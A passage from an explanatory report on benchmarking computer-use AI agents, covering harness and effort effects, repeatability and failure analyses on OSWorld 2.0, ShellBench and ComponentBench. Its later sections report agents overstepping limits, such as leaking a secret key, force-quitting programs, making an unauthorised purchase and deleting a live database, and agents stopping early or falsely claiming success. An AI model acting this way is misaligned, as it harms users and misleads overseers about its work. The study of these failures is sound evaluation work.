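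The researchers present this ninefold difference as an effect of the harness, but the model changed too, so the example can't show how much of the difference came from each. Their wider results on Online-Mind2Web are better evidence that the pairing of model and harness matters. Claude models did better in Browser Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would favour one company's models.

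Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy was the same or worse at the higher setting. However, the high setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, roughly 3,000 words. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the much higher settings of newer models affect accuracy.

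In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 9.3% of the tasks at medium effort, for $14.40 per task, and 8.3% at maximum effort, for $22.30 per task. The difference is one task out of 108. Its partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum effort, so the extra effort helped the model get further into tasks that it still did not finish.

Claude Opus 5 generally scored higher with more effort, but not at every step. The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard lists two entries for the model at each effort level and doesn't explain how they differ. The higher binary completion score at each level was 22.32% at low effort, 33.01% at medium, 36.89% at high, 33.33% at extra high and 44.33% at maximum. Someone who tested only the high and extra-high settings would have concluded that more effort makes the model worse.

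### Step budgets

A larger step budget helps only if the agent was running out of steps. The OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard also gives results for budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps:

| Step budget | GPT-5.5, completed | GPT-5.5, partial score | Claude Opus 4.7, completed | Claude Opus 4.7, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13% | 46.7% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 13% | 49.5% | 13% | 39.8% |
| 500 | 13% | 49.5% | 13.9% | 49.1% |

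At 150 steps, GPT-5.5 completed almost three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7, but at 500 steps Opus was slightly ahead. GPT-5.5 didn't fully complete any more tasks with the higher step limits, although the cost of running all 108 tasks rose from about $1,880 to $2,750.

The same step budget can allow one model several times as many actions as another. GPT-5.5 could request several actions in one step and needed about 95 steps per task with the largest budget. This version of Opus 4.7 could take only one action per step and needed about 318, so a limit of 150 steps cut off many of its runs.

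When the researchers let Opus 4.7 combine actions too, its average fell to about 161 steps, and its binary completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. The cost per task fell from about $35.80 to $33.60. This change to the harness helped more than the last 200 steps of the budget had.

Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks in the original tests, 20.6%, but cost $72.40 per task, or about $351 per completed task. Opus 4.7, when it could combine actions, completed 2.4 percentage points fewer at $185 per completed task. An organisation that needs the highest completion rate might still pay for Opus 4.8.

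### GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is not comparable with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8, as explained earlier, and the scoring rule is only one of the differences:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 72.6% | 20.6% |
| Scoring rule | Partial score | Binary completion |
| Tasks | The subset that works without internet access | All 108 |
| Benchmark release | 8 August 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
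| Reasoning effort | Whichever setting scored highest | Maximum |
| Tester | OpenAI | XLANG Lab and collaborators |

The scoring rule accounts for most of the apparent gap. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, which narrows the gap to Astra's figure from 52 points to 18. Differences in tasks and releases probably matter less. Steel.dev lists three partial scores for the older GPT-5.6 Sol: 62.6% from OpenAI, 62.72% from Snorkel AI's own run and 65.7% on the August subset. The first two are close, and the third suggests that the subset is a few points easier.

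OpenAI also reports the highest score a model reached at any effort setting. This is a reasonable way to present the model's best performance, but the highest of several scores tends to include some good luck. The company ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, and warns that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently because its instructions and tools differ.

OpenAI did not publish a binary completion rate for Astra. Four other entries on the leaderboard have partial scores between 68% and 74%, and their binary completion rates range from 31.43% to 39.25%. Astra's could well be in the same range, which would still be a large improvement on Opus 4.8. This is only a guess, because models differ in how often they finish the tasks they start.

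The most useful comparison in OpenAI's announcement is between Astra and the company's earlier model, Sol. OpenAI tested both on the same subset of tasks with the same scoring rule, so the gain of about seven points, from 65.7% to 72.6%, is fairly solid. Astra's 2.4-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is less secure, because the benchmark's makers produced the 70.2% that OpenAI lists for Opus 5. On the full set of tasks, the leaderboard's two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort have partial scores of 68.31% and 77.67%, one below Astra's 72.6% and one above it.

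### One standard harness or each developer's own?

One remedy is to test every model in the same harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that before their project, only two of the nine benchmarks they used had results for at least four of the project's models in one harness. Without such results, researchers can't tell whether a new model is better or merely has better software around it. A public harness also lets anyone with API access repeat the test.

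But using the same harness for every model can still be unfair to some of them, as the results for InternVL3.5-14B and Browser Use show. Kapoor and colleagues also compared a general-purpose harness they had built with specialised ones on two benchmarks, one for programming and one for reproducing scientific results. The specialised harness was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons. A model tested with a basic common harness may therefore score well below what it could achieve with better support.

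ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides an extreme example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. Another harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for the model. Astra scored 99.9% in that harness.

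The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With OpenAI's features, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The gap may be smaller for office work, such as a reimbursement claim, than for games. But a developer can reasonably object to a test that removes memory features its customers would have.

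Outsiders often can't inspect a developer's own harness, so they can't check whether it was tuned to one benchmark or accidentally contains answers. Kapoor and colleagues found such a fault in a public harness that came with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The worked examples it gave the model included real test tasks. The researchers noticed only when they analysed the logs, after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results. They could find the fault because they had access to the harness and the logs.

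A public harness is the better default for comparing models because other people can check the result. Researchers should use at least two, since the order of the models on MacAgentBench depended on the harness. Developers can also publish clearly labeled results from their own harnesses. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

The official OSWorld-Verified results use categories for a similar purpose. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy maintained by a company that makes its own agent, lists each entry's step limit, number of runs and whether the agent could use code. In August 2026, the best agent overall had a success rate of 90.2%, while Claude Fable 5 had 86.0% in the category for models that work without code or extra information about the screen. The categories let readers see that the two agents had different tools before comparing their scores.

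Even careful labels can't guarantee that two testers used the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice but kept its name in the API. Some resellers also offered different compressed versions of a model under one name. Testers should therefore record the date of each run and use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one.

A standard harness is less useful to a company choosing between ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork, because its staff will use each model only in its developer's product. The company would learn more by testing both products on the same sample of its own work, with the settings and permissions its staff would have.

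## If an agent completes a task once, will it do so again?

Suppose a company gives ChatGPT Work last month's invoices, and the agent fills in the spreadsheet correctly. The company knows that the agent can do the job, but not whether it would succeed if given the same invoices again. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in online business software, includes an expense claim that several models attempted three times each. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A tester who ran each model only once could have ranked either one far ahead of the other.

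### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers measure repeatability by running each task several times and reporting two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs of a task, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any three must include a success. On this pass^3 estimate, an agent doing a weekly chore would probably fail at least once in three weeks.

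A simpler estimate cubes the success rate, which gives 0.8³, or about 51%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for checking agent tests, uses this method. The estimate tends to be slightly too high when there are only a few runs.

A benchmark reports the average of these figures over all its tasks, so two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^k. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and one agent always completes the first and never the second, while another completes each task half the time. Both have a success rate of 50%. But the first agent has a pass^3 of 50% and a pass@3 of 50%, while the second has a pass^3 of 12.5% and a pass@3 of 87.5%. The first agent is easier to work with, because its user can learn which task to give it.

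Pass@k is useful when someone can easily recognise a good result. For example, a programmer with reliable tests can run an agent three times and keep the version that passes. Pass^k is the better guide for an agent that works unsupervised, such as one that pays invoices overnight. On MacAgentBench, Claude's pass^4 in OpenClaw was about 27 points below its pass@4. Help Net Security thought this gap mattered most for a Mac left to do chores unattended.

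Testers also have to decide what to do with runs that failed for reasons outside the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* runs each task five times and excludes runs in which, for example, the test machine crashed or the account ran out of credit. This assesses the agent more fairly, but a customer whose task stopped when a server went down would still count that run as a failure.

### Repeated runs on OSWorld

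Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied repeatability on OSWorld's short desktop tasks, using GPT-5 in Agent S3, an open harness from the same line of research. Over ten runs of each task, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it therefore solved fewer than half in all ten runs.

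The same combination had an average success rate of 57.6% in the study's three-run tests. If every run of every task had an independent 57.6% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded ten times in a row on only about 0.4% of the tasks. The actual figure was 36%, so the agent was almost certain to succeed on a large group of tasks, while its chances on others were closer to even. A user therefore can't apply the average to a particular task.

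The researchers considered three possible causes of the inconsistent results: randomness during a run, instructions with more than one reasonable meaning, and differences in the plan the agent chose. They tested each by changing the conditions and running every task three times.

### Why removing randomness did not suffice

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each point it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. The researchers tested three open models at this setting with batch-invariant inference, which stops other requests on the same server from slightly altering the calculations. GPT-5's API required a temperature of 1, so an outsider could not run the same experiment on it.

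In a further test, they also fixed the plan. The model wrote a list of steps after seeing the instruction and the first screenshot, then followed that list in every run.

| Model | Condition | Average success rate | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Normal | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Fixed decoding | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Fixed decoding and plan | 31.3% | 21.9% |
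| OpenCUA | Normal | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| OpenCUA | Fixed decoding | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| OpenCUA | Fixed decoding and plan | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Normal | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Fixed decoding | 29.0% | 20.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Fixed decoding and plan | 26.4% | 16.9% |

Fixed decoding helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen, which reliably solved 20 fewer tasks on net. None of the models became fully repeatable. Every model's average success rate was still at least seven percentage points higher than the share of tasks it solved in all three runs, and the two figures would have been equal if the model had produced the same result in every run of a task.

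Repeated runs can differ partly because the computer itself varies. A menu may open slightly later in one run, so the screenshot doesn't show it. A model with fixed decoding responds identically to identical screenshots, but even a small difference can lead to another action, which produces a different screen. After a few dozen steps, two runs can reach quite different screens.

With fixed decoding, an agent whose most probable first click is wrong will also make that mistake in every run, whereas an agent with some randomness will sometimes choose correctly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that removing randomness also makes it harder for an agent to adapt to small changes during a run. Consistency is of little use to a customer if the agent consistently does poorly. In *SaaS-Bench*, for example, the Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three attempts at the expense claim.

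The fixed plans had mixed results too. They brought Qwen almost back to its starting level and helped OpenCUA slightly more, but erased most of UI-TARS's gain. This is unsurprising, since the model wrote each plan before opening any menus.

### Cosmetic changes to the screen

Most people's desktops look different from a benchmark's. The researchers made two altered versions of OSWorld's desktop, both with a different cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock (the bar of program icons), and one with different wallpaper as well. They then compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of one run on the normal desktop and one on each altered version.

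Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three normal runs, but only 55.7% across the mixed set, a net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, and Kimi K2.5 from 35.7% to 35.5%. Only Claude's fall was statistically significant, so GPT-5's could be chance. The changes to the test machine were minor. A person would get used to them in seconds, and none affected how the programs worked. A customer's desktop, with its notifications and unfamiliar programs, would differ from the test machine much more.

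### Clearer instructions, feedback and saved plans

Clearer instructions made a bigger difference. For each OSWorld task, GPT-5 read the grading script and added whatever the grader checked but the instruction didn't mention. Human reviewers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions, because 20 made the task impossible and five gave too much away. One of those five included the web address that the agent was supposed to find.

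The researchers also tried two kinds of feedback with the original instructions. After a failed attempt, the agent received either a message to try again or a short explanation from a simulated user. It could retry up to five times.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
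| Original, told to try again after a failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, told what was wrong after a failure | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

*Share of OSWorld tasks solved in all three runs. With feedback, a run may include up to five retries.*

One instruction asked the agent to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the grader required changing it for all future documents. Once the simulated user explained this, GPT-5 found the right setting. In another task, Kimi was asked to add a note to a slide. It attached a comment, but the grader required text in the speaker notes. Both first attempts were reasonable, and a human assistant might have made the same choices.

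These gains probably overstate what ordinary users could achieve by writing more carefully, because the rewritten instructions also compensated for faulty graders. One task asked for five addresses in Shenzhen, but the grading script required exactly three. The agent failed all three runs with the original instruction, although those runs would have better served a user who wanted five addresses. It passed all three when the rewritten instruction asked for three addresses.

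The simulated user had similar advantages. It sent messages only after the grader had detected a failure, and it had access to what the grader was checking for. When Claude changed the wrong display setting, the simulated user gave Claude the exact name and value of the correct one. A real user would first have to notice the problem and work out what had caused it.

Feedback that only told Kimi to try again raised its result by about 14 points, and adding the explanation raised it by another 14. For GPT-5, the explanation raised the result by 7.5 points beyond the gain from extra attempts. So even with this unusually well-informed user, part of the improvement came from having more chances.

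The last experiment started with the clearer instructions. A language model then compared an agent's successful and failed runs and wrote advice for the next attempt. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 57.6%, and Kimi rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then recovered to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude often worked by writing code, so the model reviewing its runs couldn't see all the changes on the screen and gave incomplete advice.

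A company with a recurring chore could try something similar by saving notes from successful runs. It would have to check for itself which runs succeeded, because the experiment relied on the benchmark's grader for that. Claude's results are also a reason to test the agent again after adding the notes.

Newer agents can be much more consistent on short tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at low reasoning effort. The agent completed 42 tasks (84%) in every run, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. Only 4% of the tasks had mixed results, compared with about 42% for GPT-5 in Agent S3 over ten runs. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because a task is more likely to have mixed results over ten runs than over five. The 50 tasks may also not be typical of OSWorld's 361. Some of the six failures may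 come from faulty tasks, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld.

### ShellBench

People often want help with messier tasks than those in OSWorld. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, checking a bill and choosing an appointment. The agents worked through a command line, other tools and connections to simulated applications, so the results are weak evidence of how well they use a mouse.

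The researchers started with more than ten million anonymised requests from users of personal AI assistants. They grouped similar requests and had a language model describe a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers then built tasks around these scenarios, with a median of 188 files per task, including old notes and contradictory emails. Two people checked each simulated workspace, and two senior reviewers had to approve the finished task.

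In one task, the user wants a restaurant for dinner with three friends. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but a recent email says it is closed for a private event. Another has a free table, but at a branch that is too far away. The agent must also account for two allergies, the group's usual budget and a voucher, then write a short note naming the files it used to decide on cost and timing.

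Twelve models attempted each of the 100 tasks in five harnesses, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks, and scripts graded the other ten. A run passed only if it met every requirement, and the median task graded by GPT-6.1 Sol had 7.5 requirements.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 62.5%. It attempted 1,500 cases three times each, where a case is one task in one harness at one level of effort. It succeeded at least once in 75.1% of cases and all three times in 48.8%.

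The difference between 75.1% and 48.8% means that about 26% of cases had mixed results. If every run had had the same independent 62.5% chance of success, Astra would have succeeded three times in a row in 0.625³, or about 24%, of cases. The same assumption predicts the rest of the pattern, and the average success rate makes it possible to work out how many of the mixed cases had one success and how many had two:

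| Successes in three runs | GPT-6 Astra | Expected with equal, independent odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

The two columns differ so much because the cases varied greatly in difficulty. Astra succeeded every time in about half of them and failed every time in a quarter. This is better for users than the same odds on every task would be, because a person who tries the agent on a recurring task will often learn what to expect. But three successes don't prove that a task is safe to delegate, since an agent with an 80% chance of success would still succeed three times in a row about half the time.

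Averaged over all models and harnesses, the success rate was 44.4%. The agents succeeded at least once in 61.2% of cases and all three times in 28.2%, so in a third of cases they succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Astra was therefore both more consistent and more successful than the average configuration.

### How much of the variation came from the judge?

Some of the mixed results may have come from inconsistent grading. Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. The judge could therefore also grade three equally good answers differently. Forty submissions are too few to estimate how many of the mixed results have this cause, but it could be a substantial share.

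The researchers also compared the judge's decisions on individual requirements with human decisions, and the two agreed on 250 of 278 (89.9%). People confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so the judge seems more likely to be wrong when it gives a fail. The researchers deliberately sampled different kinds of decision, so these rates may not apply to the benchmark as a whole. No one independently graded complete submissions.

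The all-or-nothing rule also counts some useful answers as failures. In the dinner task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 met every requirement except naming the right files. The user had asked for those file names, so this was an omission, but most people would find these answers much more useful than a recommendation for a closed restaurant.

When the researchers rescored the runs without the requirements to name sources and reject outdated information, Astra's average rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. Even the original score doesn't show whether an answer failed because of a small omission or a serious safety problem, a difference that matters to users. Of all runs, 15.7% broke at least one safety requirement.

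### ShellBench's harness results

The harness mattered much less on ShellBench than on MacAgentBench, where changing it nearly doubled Claude's success rate. Across the 11 models that ran in all five ShellBench harnesses, the harness averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. All five gave the model a command line and tools, while the weakest harness on MacAgentBench offered only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. ShellBench therefore compares only well-equipped harnesses, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that models gain from better tools.

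The averages hide larger differences for individual models:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
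| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored almost 18 points lower in Claude Code than in Pi. It left no files for the grader in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs and in none of its Pi runs. This could explain most of the gap, and it suggests that the model and harness worked poorly together rather than that the model was unable to do the tasks.

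Across the 11 models, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for only 0.4%. The rest came from particular pairings of model and harness and from chance. But some of the 11 are weak models that few people would choose for difficult work. Among the five best, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%, so the harness matters more once a buyer has ruled out the weaker models.

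The harness also affected consistency. Astra's average success rate was only 2.3 points higher in Codex than in OpenClaw, but it succeeded in all three runs in 54.7% of cases in Codex and 47.7% in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, the figure was 37.7%. These figures are more useful than the averages to someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised.

The three leading models had average success rates within 1.1 points of each other, but the researchers estimate that a run cost $1.10 with Astra, $0.83 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Despite its higher cost, Astra was only slightly more consistent than Sol, succeeding all three times in 48.8% of cases compared with Sol's 45.8%. Cost also varied by harness. Astra cost about $0.60 per run in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, and did slightly better in Pi.

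Several of the researchers help maintain OpenClaw, which had the highest average of the five harnesses. Its lead over Pi was only 0.01 points, and the preprint also reports that Codex came first and OpenClaw fourth after the rescoring. The first four harnesses were so close that their order means very little. The use of GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge is a more serious concern, because it was also one of the models in the comparison. The team has designated only 20 of the 100 tasks for public release, so outsiders will be able to rerun only those with another judge. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

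The scores may not apply to the products consumers use. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage, noted that the researchers had not tested Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots or Anthropic's Claude Duet in their own harnesses. Muse Wonder Full's results show how much the harness could affect a score.

### When the average stays the same

Overall scores can be stable even when results on individual tasks are not. For a typical ShellBench configuration, the average success rate varied by about two points between the three attempts, because tasks that went better in one attempt largely offset those that went worse.

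*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 web tasks, each focused on one part of a page, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. A person needs fewer than three actions per task on average and finishes in about five seconds. A script checks whether the page ends up in the right state.

The researchers ran four models twice on 278 of the tasks, using the same harness and model service both times. When GPT-5 mini had only screenshots and had to click at pixel positions, its success rate was 52.5% in both runs, but the outcome changed on 48 tasks (17.3%). It passed 24 of these only in the first run and the other 24 only in the second.

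They also tested the models in Browser-Use, a harness that provides information about the structure of the page as well as screenshots.

| Model | Average success, screenshots only | Tasks that changed outcome | Average success, Browser-Use | Tasks that changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 9.4% | 95.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.6% | 12.2% | 85.4% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.0% | 13.7% | 87.1% | 5.8% |
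| GPT-5 mini | 52.5% | 17.3% | 86.7% | 7.9% |

No model's success rate differed by more than 1.4 points between its two runs, so a single run of all 278 tasks would have been enough to show that Gemini 3 Flash was well ahead of GPT-5 mini with screenshots only. But a developer who wants to know whether GPT-5 mini can operate a particular slider needs to test that slider several times. Even two runs can miss some unreliable tasks, since an agent that succeeds at a task half the time will get the same result in both runs half the time.

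Every model had fewer changed outcomes in Browser-Use, partly because the models succeeded more often there, which left fewer tasks that they could fail in one run and pass in the other. The extra information may also have let the models guess less when finding a control on the screen.

The changes were most common on medium and hard tasks and on controls that require dragging. People usually set a slider with one movement, but agents often found the right slider and then moved it too far or not far enough. Unreliable steps like this make longer jobs more likely to fail. If a booking form has five controls and an agent has an independent 80% chance of setting each one correctly, it will complete the form about 33% of the time. An agent that checks its work and corrects mistakes could do better.

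## What mistakes do agents make, and can they be foreseen?

*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes most failures on its long tasks to agents losing track of the job. Inability to click a button or write a script is rarely the cause. Agents drop instructions, miss messages, guess when they should ask, and stop without checking the result. Some of these mistakes only waste time, but others, such as publishing a password, can harm the user more than leaving the task undone.

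### Dropped instructions and missed messages

In the benchmark's purchasing task, the agent must add approved purchases to a workbook that contains a protected row. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code rather than working in the spreadsheet program, and it overwrote the protected row instead of adding new ones. Agents also failed to follow simpler constraints, such as a file format or naming rule.

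When a manager's messages changed the budget and supplier after an agent had planned an order, the agent often kept following the old rules. Claude Opus 4.7 left a protected row unchanged but missed an approval for Salesforce software, while another model failed the same task for a different reason.

Agents also lose details they have already found. A long task may require an exact figure from hundreds of steps earlier, but agents often keep only a summary in their reasoning. Opus 4.7, for example, lost details of the daily allowance and the attachments before it submitted the reimbursement claim. Agents might avoid some of these errors by saving the details in a file and rereading it before submitting.

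### Guessing instead of asking

In the visa task, weaker agents submitted the application without asking the user about the shortfall in the bank certificate. A careful agent asks for a new certificate and then questions inconsistencies in the replacement.

Six of the 108 tasks require the agent to ask this kind of question. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on them, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that need visual precision. Six tasks are too few to establish that one model is better at asking. Asking more questions isn't always better, since a user who has to confirm every detail might as well do the task alone.

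### Unchecked work and false reports of success

In one task, agents had to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing. They read the dimensions and produced parts that looked reasonable but had the wrong geometry. Measuring the finished parts against the drawing would have revealed the problem.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in 108 runs by each of four models, and people verified the labels. A run could have several:

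| What happened | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early or wrongly claimed to be done | 83.3% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| Repeated recovery attempts without progress | 56.5% | 90.7% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| Lost track of the goal or its constraints | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 81.5% |
| Misread the screen | 20.4% | 46.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 31.5% |

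The first label covers both false reports of success and runs in which the agent stopped without checking its work well enough, so the figures don't mean that agents misled users in four runs out of five. But they show that an agent's decision to stop is poor evidence that the task is complete. GPT-5.5 fully completed only 14 of the 108 tasks and ran out of steps on one, so it usually stopped with work unfinished and plenty of steps left.

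A separate analysis divided the runs into blocks of five steps and classified what the agent was doing in each. Interpreting the screen took up 15.5% of the blocks and checking results 9.8%. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% for every model, even though most of these runs ended with mistakes still in the work.

The researchers expect large gains from more monitoring and self-repair, which is plausible. But Opus 4.7 made repeated recovery attempts without progress in about nine runs out of ten, so more attempts alone may not be enough. The model would also have to identify what had gone wrong.

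### Actions nobody requested

A harmless request can lead to a harmful action. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent had to upload a project to GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. It did so, but it also published a secret key that was in one of the project's files. In an audio-mixing task, an agent saw that the disk had only about 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system.

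Agents also used drastic methods to get past obstacles. The researchers examined 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Opus 4.7 on each task. In 72 of them (33%), the agent bypassed the normal interface, for example by changing system settings, force-quitting programs or sending hidden requests to a website. In 30 runs (14%), it extracted data that the application doesn't show to users. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

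Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface in 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in 27. Most of the difference is due to Opus changing system settings far more often. These counts don't measure damage. Reading a web page's hidden data may be a harmless shortcut on a test machine, but force-quitting a program on an employee's computer could destroy unsaved work.

Similar failures have happened in ordinary use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite two cases. OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase without getting the user's confirmation, and an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody has a count of comparable runs that went well. The Operator case suggests that a payment system that blocks purchases until the user approves them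 is safer than relying on the agent to ask.

Agents may be more likely to take a harmful shortcut when the safe method doesn't work. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 simulated tasks in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The agent chooses between a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. On average, models chose the harmful tool in 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% under pressure.

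Tool names also affected how often models chose the harmful tool. Under maximum pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose it in 10.5% of cases when its name revealed the danger and in 40.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the models had been told about the consequences in both conditions. These rates don't predict how often a current agent will misbehave on an everyday task such as booking a hotel, because office software rarely offers such a stark choice and the models date from 2025 or earlier. They are still a good reason to test agents on tasks where the obvious method fails.

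### ShellBench's safety failures

ShellBench includes safety requirements in ordinary errands. In one task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but it fails if its reply to the clinic reveals the entry. Koc and colleagues found that 8,340 of the 53,100 runs (15.7%) broke at least one safety requirement. Of those, 2,589 had met every requirement for a correct result, or about one in ten of all runs with a correct result. A user who checked only the answer could miss these safety failures.

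| Model | Success rate | All runs that broke a safety requirement | Runs with a correct result that broke one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |

The three most successful models also had the fewest safety failures, but a model's success rate is an imperfect predictor of its safety. Gemini succeeded far more often than Kimi but also broke safety requirements more often. This is partly because Gemini left no files in about 13% of its runs in two of the harnesses, and an empty run fails every requirement. Excluding empty runs lowers Gemini's safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%, close to Kimi's 14.1%.

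Some of the failures were omissions. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety requirement that agents failed most often, in 79.5% of runs, was to keep a child's school pickup covered. An answer fails this requirement even if it only leaves out the pickup and does nothing to disrupt it. In a task about freight charges, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of runs. This is stronger evidence of a dangerous mistake, because a user who followed the advice could lose money.

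The model judge also made mistakes. When people rechecked a sample of its decisions on safety requirements, they confirmed only 10 of 17 fails but 81 of 84 passes. The 15.7% isn't necessarily too high, though, because the judge passed 94% of all individual safety requirements, and even a low error rate among that many passes could add up to many missed violations. If the sample's error rates held throughout, every 1,000 decisions would include about 25 false alarms and 34 missed violations, but the sample is too small for either estimate to be precise. The pass-or-fail requirements also don't measure how much harm each violation would cause.

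### Can people tell which tasks will fail?

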